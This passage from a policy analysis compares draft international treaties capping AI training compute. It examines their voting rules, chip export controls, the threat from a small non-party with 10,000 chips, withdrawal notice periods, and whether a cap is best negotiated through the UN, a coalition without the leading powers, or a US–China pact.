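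An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body could propose a change to the cap, which either government could veto. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the cap alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

The two governments could also amend the treaty itself. Other parties could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members. This draft replaces the Vienna Convention's default rule on amendments, so a state that joined under one cap could later be bound by a lower one that it had opposed.

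The veto would also cover individual projects. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and give written approval for every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, can reach the lower figure in about a week. Either government could therefore block a fairly small project at a university in Brazil.

Inspecting a suspicious site would need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centre. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each government run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learns. If either country became convinced that the other was cheating, it could act without the council's permission.

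Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement. Those states could still rent chips located in a member state, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues say parties could ban that too. Scher and colleagues hope that access to chips will persuade states to join, much as trade limits helped persuade states to join the ozone treaty.

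Their draft goes much further than the ozone treaty if persuasion fails, and as a last resort would let a party sabotage, seize or bomb the computers of any state that was trying to build superintelligence, including a non-party. Any unauthorised training run above the cap would count as such an attempt. The right not to join would then mean little. The legal basis is also doubtful, because a treaty cannot take away a non-party's rights, and its parties cannot license one another to use force that the UN Charter forbids. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence and extend it to pre-emptive attacks, an extension that many states do not accept.

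### The same cap with majority voting

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same cap and many of the same articles, but very different decision rules.

| | Scher and colleagues | *Tentative Draft* |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training runs | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Founding states | United States and China lead | None named |
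| Condition for entry into force | Silent | Silent |
| Council | United States and China at first | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Changing the cap | Consensus of the council | Majority of council members voting, after 24 hours of seeking consensus |
| Amending the treaty | Consensus of the council | Fails if any party objects |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Consensus of the council | Majority of the council |
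| Selling AI chips to non-parties | Normally refused | Normally refused |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, and the state gives up or disables its large chip clusters | The same |

Under the *Tentative Draft*, eight council members could raise or lower the cap even if the United States and China both voted against the change. Six would be enough if only ten members attended, the minimum for a valid meeting. Neither government seems likely to accept this. The United States rejected the 1982 rules on seabed mining partly because it feared losing votes in the new authority, and it has much more at stake in AI.

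Majority voting does have an advantage for a cap, because a fixed number of FLOP becomes less strict as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in four years would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train today.

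Hovi and Sprinz found that a veto over changes protects the existing rule, and Scher and colleagues rely on this in their draft treaty to stop governments from relaxing the cap. But a government that wanted a looser cap could veto every reduction and wait for more efficient training methods to make the existing cap less restrictive. The draft would ban research into such methods, though Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may continue. Drafters could also have the cap fall by a set fraction each year unless the council agreed to hold it steady. A veto would then protect the yearly reductions, which would be meant to offset gains in efficiency.

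There is also no provision on entry into force, so the treaty would take effect only once every negotiating state had consented. That would suit a treaty that the United States and China negotiated alone, but if a hundred states took part, each would have a veto.

### Who could stop a cap

According to an Oxford paper of November 2025, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI that attributes to China 1.12 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips it covers, or less than 6 per cent. The two shares are not directly comparable, because chips vary in power and the count sorts them by owner, not by location, so the countries' ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

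If the Oxford shares are roughly right, a clause requiring ratification by states with 60 per cent of AI compute would give the United States, but not China, a veto. China could block entry into force on its own only if the clause required more than 85 per cent. Naming both countries as states whose ratification is required, as the test-ban treaty does with 44 states, would be simpler and would not depend on disputed or outdated data.

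Requiring ratification by only the United States and China would carry less risk than requiring it from 44 states, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does. The cap would achieve little without both countries, so supporters would lose little by waiting for them. China's participation is essential even though it has a much smaller share of compute than the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

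Some states with little AI compute could also undermine a cap, because they control the supply of chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make the special memory that AI chips need. If one of these suppliers kept selling to non-parties, the policy of denying them chips would be much weaker.

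Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem too, because China would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement already used for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors.

### A non-party with 10,000 chips

Suppose the United States, China and nearly every other state join a cap, but one small country stays out. It has 10,000 AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed. At 2025 prices the chips would cost a little over $300 million. They would make up about 0.05 per cent of the chips in Epoch AI's count, so the treaty would cover more than 99.9 per cent of the regulated activity.

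Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about 290 days.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals that set the limit elsewhere. The lowest threshold, 10^21 FLOP, is in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

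Scholefield and colleagues favour a conditional treaty. Under it, developers above a compute threshold would face strict oversight, and a network of AI safety institutes (public bodies that test AI models) could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable. The table shows how soon the small country could pass each threshold, and how soon with a tenth as many chips.

| Threshold in FLOP | Where it comes from | With 10,000 chips | With 1,000 chips |
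|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | 4 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 | Bilge, joint laboratory only | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues, ban | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 | PauseAI; also the EU's line for "systemic risk" | 29 days | 290 days |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | Bilge, ban for everyone | 72 days | 2 years |
| 10^26 | Reporting line in a 2023 US order, since revoked | 290 days | 8 years |

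The country could break any of these limits within a year, but that would not necessarily undermine the cap. A single run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model trained with less compute than dozens that already exist. Members could still use those older models, so they might reasonably ignore the new one. The danger begins when the outsider can train a model more capable than any the members have, or when a member believes that it soon will. In a year, 10,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and nobody knows whether a run of that size would be dangerous.

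The damage a country can do by staying outside the treaty also depends on the purpose of the cap. If governments want to slow job losses or calm military competition, a country with 0.05 per cent of the chips can do little to undermine the result. If they fear that one misaligned model could kill people everywhere, a single outsider could undo the whole benefit, as in Maggi and Morelli's basic model.

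The problem gets worse each year as training an equally capable model takes less compute. A model that requires 10^26 FLOP today would take the 10,000 chips 290 days to train. If the requirement falls threefold every year, the same chips could match it in 96 days after one year, 32 days after two, and less than four days after four. The country could also still take 290 days but use only about 1,100 chips after two years and 120 after four.

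Small clusters are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The country in the example starts near that threshold, and a year later it could do the same work with a third as many chips. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will become unworkable sooner than monitoring declared sites or tracking new chips.

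Members would start with poor information about where existing chips are. Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips it counted, although it looked only for large facilities. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Intelligence agencies and inspectors could presumably find many more. If members also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began.

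Refusing to sell new chips would help, since AI chips usually last only a few years, but would not solve the problem alone. Suppose the small country lost a third of its chips each year and could not replace them. If compute needs fell threefold over the same year, the remaining chips could still do twice as much training as the full stock could a year earlier. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold by itself, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A cap would have to slow research as well as chip sales, and a non-party could continue its own research.

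### How quickly members could leave

Members that saw an outsider catching up might want to leave the treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how much notice they should have to give. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, that some states with less capacity have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, reputation is the main reason to comply.

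Finke recommends requiring four months' notice for withdrawal. He considers a scenario in which a non-party that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the compute limit and begins to build a data centre. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it, and the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, a little over a quarter had shorter notice periods.

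Finke assumes a fairly high cap, about as much compute as one American data centre contributes to a leading training run today. He has in mind sites of around a gigawatt, which could hold about a million H100s. Such a site would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, the outsider would need only a small site, which it could probably build in less than four months or might already have. Finke notes that construction times could shorten if the agreement restricted smaller data centres.

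Suppose the small country with 10,000 chips starts a run of 10^26 FLOP and a member gives notice of withdrawal the same day. If the treaty requires four months' notice, the member can resume training when the outsider is about two-fifths of the way through its run. If it requires twelve months' notice, the outsider finishes about eleven weeks before the member can leave.

Under both full drafts, a departing member would also have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, so it could not join a race even after leaving. Those drafts rely on pressure and force to stop the outsider. Finke's shorter notice period would let members protect themselves by racing, but one small country could then cause the treaty to collapse. With a strict exit rule, however, a government may refuse to join because it could not leave in an emergency.

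Finke suggests that a non-party's sudden progress might also justify leaving under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Ukraine invoked the article for the landmine treaty. The argument looks weak for a compute cap, because anyone drafting one would foresee such progress.

He also recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising the cap. A simpler version would have the treaty expire unless the members agreed to extend it. If an extension needed consensus, one member could end the cap by objecting.

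### Four routes against the same outsider

The best argument for negotiating a cap by consensus at the UN is that every state could take part, including small countries, the leading powers and the chip suppliers. A text that all of them accepted would have a strong claim to legitimacy. States could begin with general duties and add a numerical cap later. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, modelled partly on the climate convention.

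But the small country would also have a veto, and it could refuse any cap below 10^26 FLOP. A cap at that level would let it use all its chips for more than nine months to train a single model. The other states would have to accept that figure, pay the country to accept a lower one, or give up. Delay would also be harmful, since the talks on autonomous weapons have lasted twelve years and the compute needed for a dangerous model could fall ninefold in two.

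A UN vote would remove the small country's veto. Most governments have no company that trains leading models, so they would give up little by supporting a cap, and a two-thirds majority seems achievable. Their membership would be useful because a company could not escape an American or Chinese limit by moving to one of them. But the United States and China could both stay out. Even if all the other 191 UN members joined, the treaty would cover 99 per cent of UN members but only about 10 per cent of AI compute, and the compute left out would matter far more than 10,000 chips in a small country. The shipping vote suggests that the United States might also press governments to change sides before the text was adopted.

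States that favoured a cap could instead write a treaty without the leading powers, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions. They could move quickly and choose a strict limit. The strongest version of such a treaty would include the Netherlands and South Korea, with Taiwan taking part by declaration. Those three could refuse to supply chips, memory or equipment to anyone outside the treaty, including the United States and China, whereas landmine campaigners had no such power over the countries that stayed out.

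Using it would be very risky for them. South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their security, all three sell heavily to American or Chinese customers, and China is developing its own chip industry. The millions of chips already in American and Chinese data centres would also keep working. Without the suppliers, the treaty would mostly bind states that had no plans to train large models. Unlike clearing mines, giving up large training runs would not protect a country's own people, because a dangerous model could still be trained elsewhere. The group could still test inspection methods and prepare a text that larger powers might later adopt.

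An agreement between the United States and China, later opened to others, deals best with a small country that might refuse to join. It needs only two governments to begin, and they have about 90 per cent of the compute. Each would be restraining the rival it fears most. Together they could offer the small country monitored access to chips if it joined, and cut off its chip supply and much of its trade if it refused. Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition to attract nearly every state. Trade negotiations in the 1990s give them some support, since few countries stayed out of the new rules after the two largest markets left the old agreement, GATT.

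The core countries would have to open the deal to others soon. The remaining 10 per cent of compute is about 200 times what the small country has, and Scher and colleagues think that a bilateral deal without worldwide enforcement would last only a couple of years before another country caught up. The deal could also collapse because a new American president might withdraw from it, as has happened twice with the Paris Agreement.

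The main objection is that two states would be setting a limit for everyone. Most of the companies that build leading models are based in those two states, and they could keep the models they had already trained above the cap while other countries could not train their own. This is slightly less unfair because some of the older models are free for anyone to download. The two governments could also agree between themselves to raise the cap, although people everywhere would bear the risk. Many governments would complain, as China once did about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that two powers were protecting their own lead.

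That resentment could make the cap harder to enforce. The two powers would need other countries to control chip sales, admit inspectors and report suspicious sites. A government that saw the cap as a cartel would have more reason to hide a few thousand chips, and small clusters are the hardest for inspectors to detect.

The founders could reduce this drawback without giving every state a veto. They could keep the rule that both of them must agree to any increase in the cap, and also require the agreement of a majority of the other parties. Those parties could then stop the founders from raising the cap, but no single small country could block a reduction. The ozone treaty requires similar separate majorities for some decisions, one of developing countries and one of the remaining parties.
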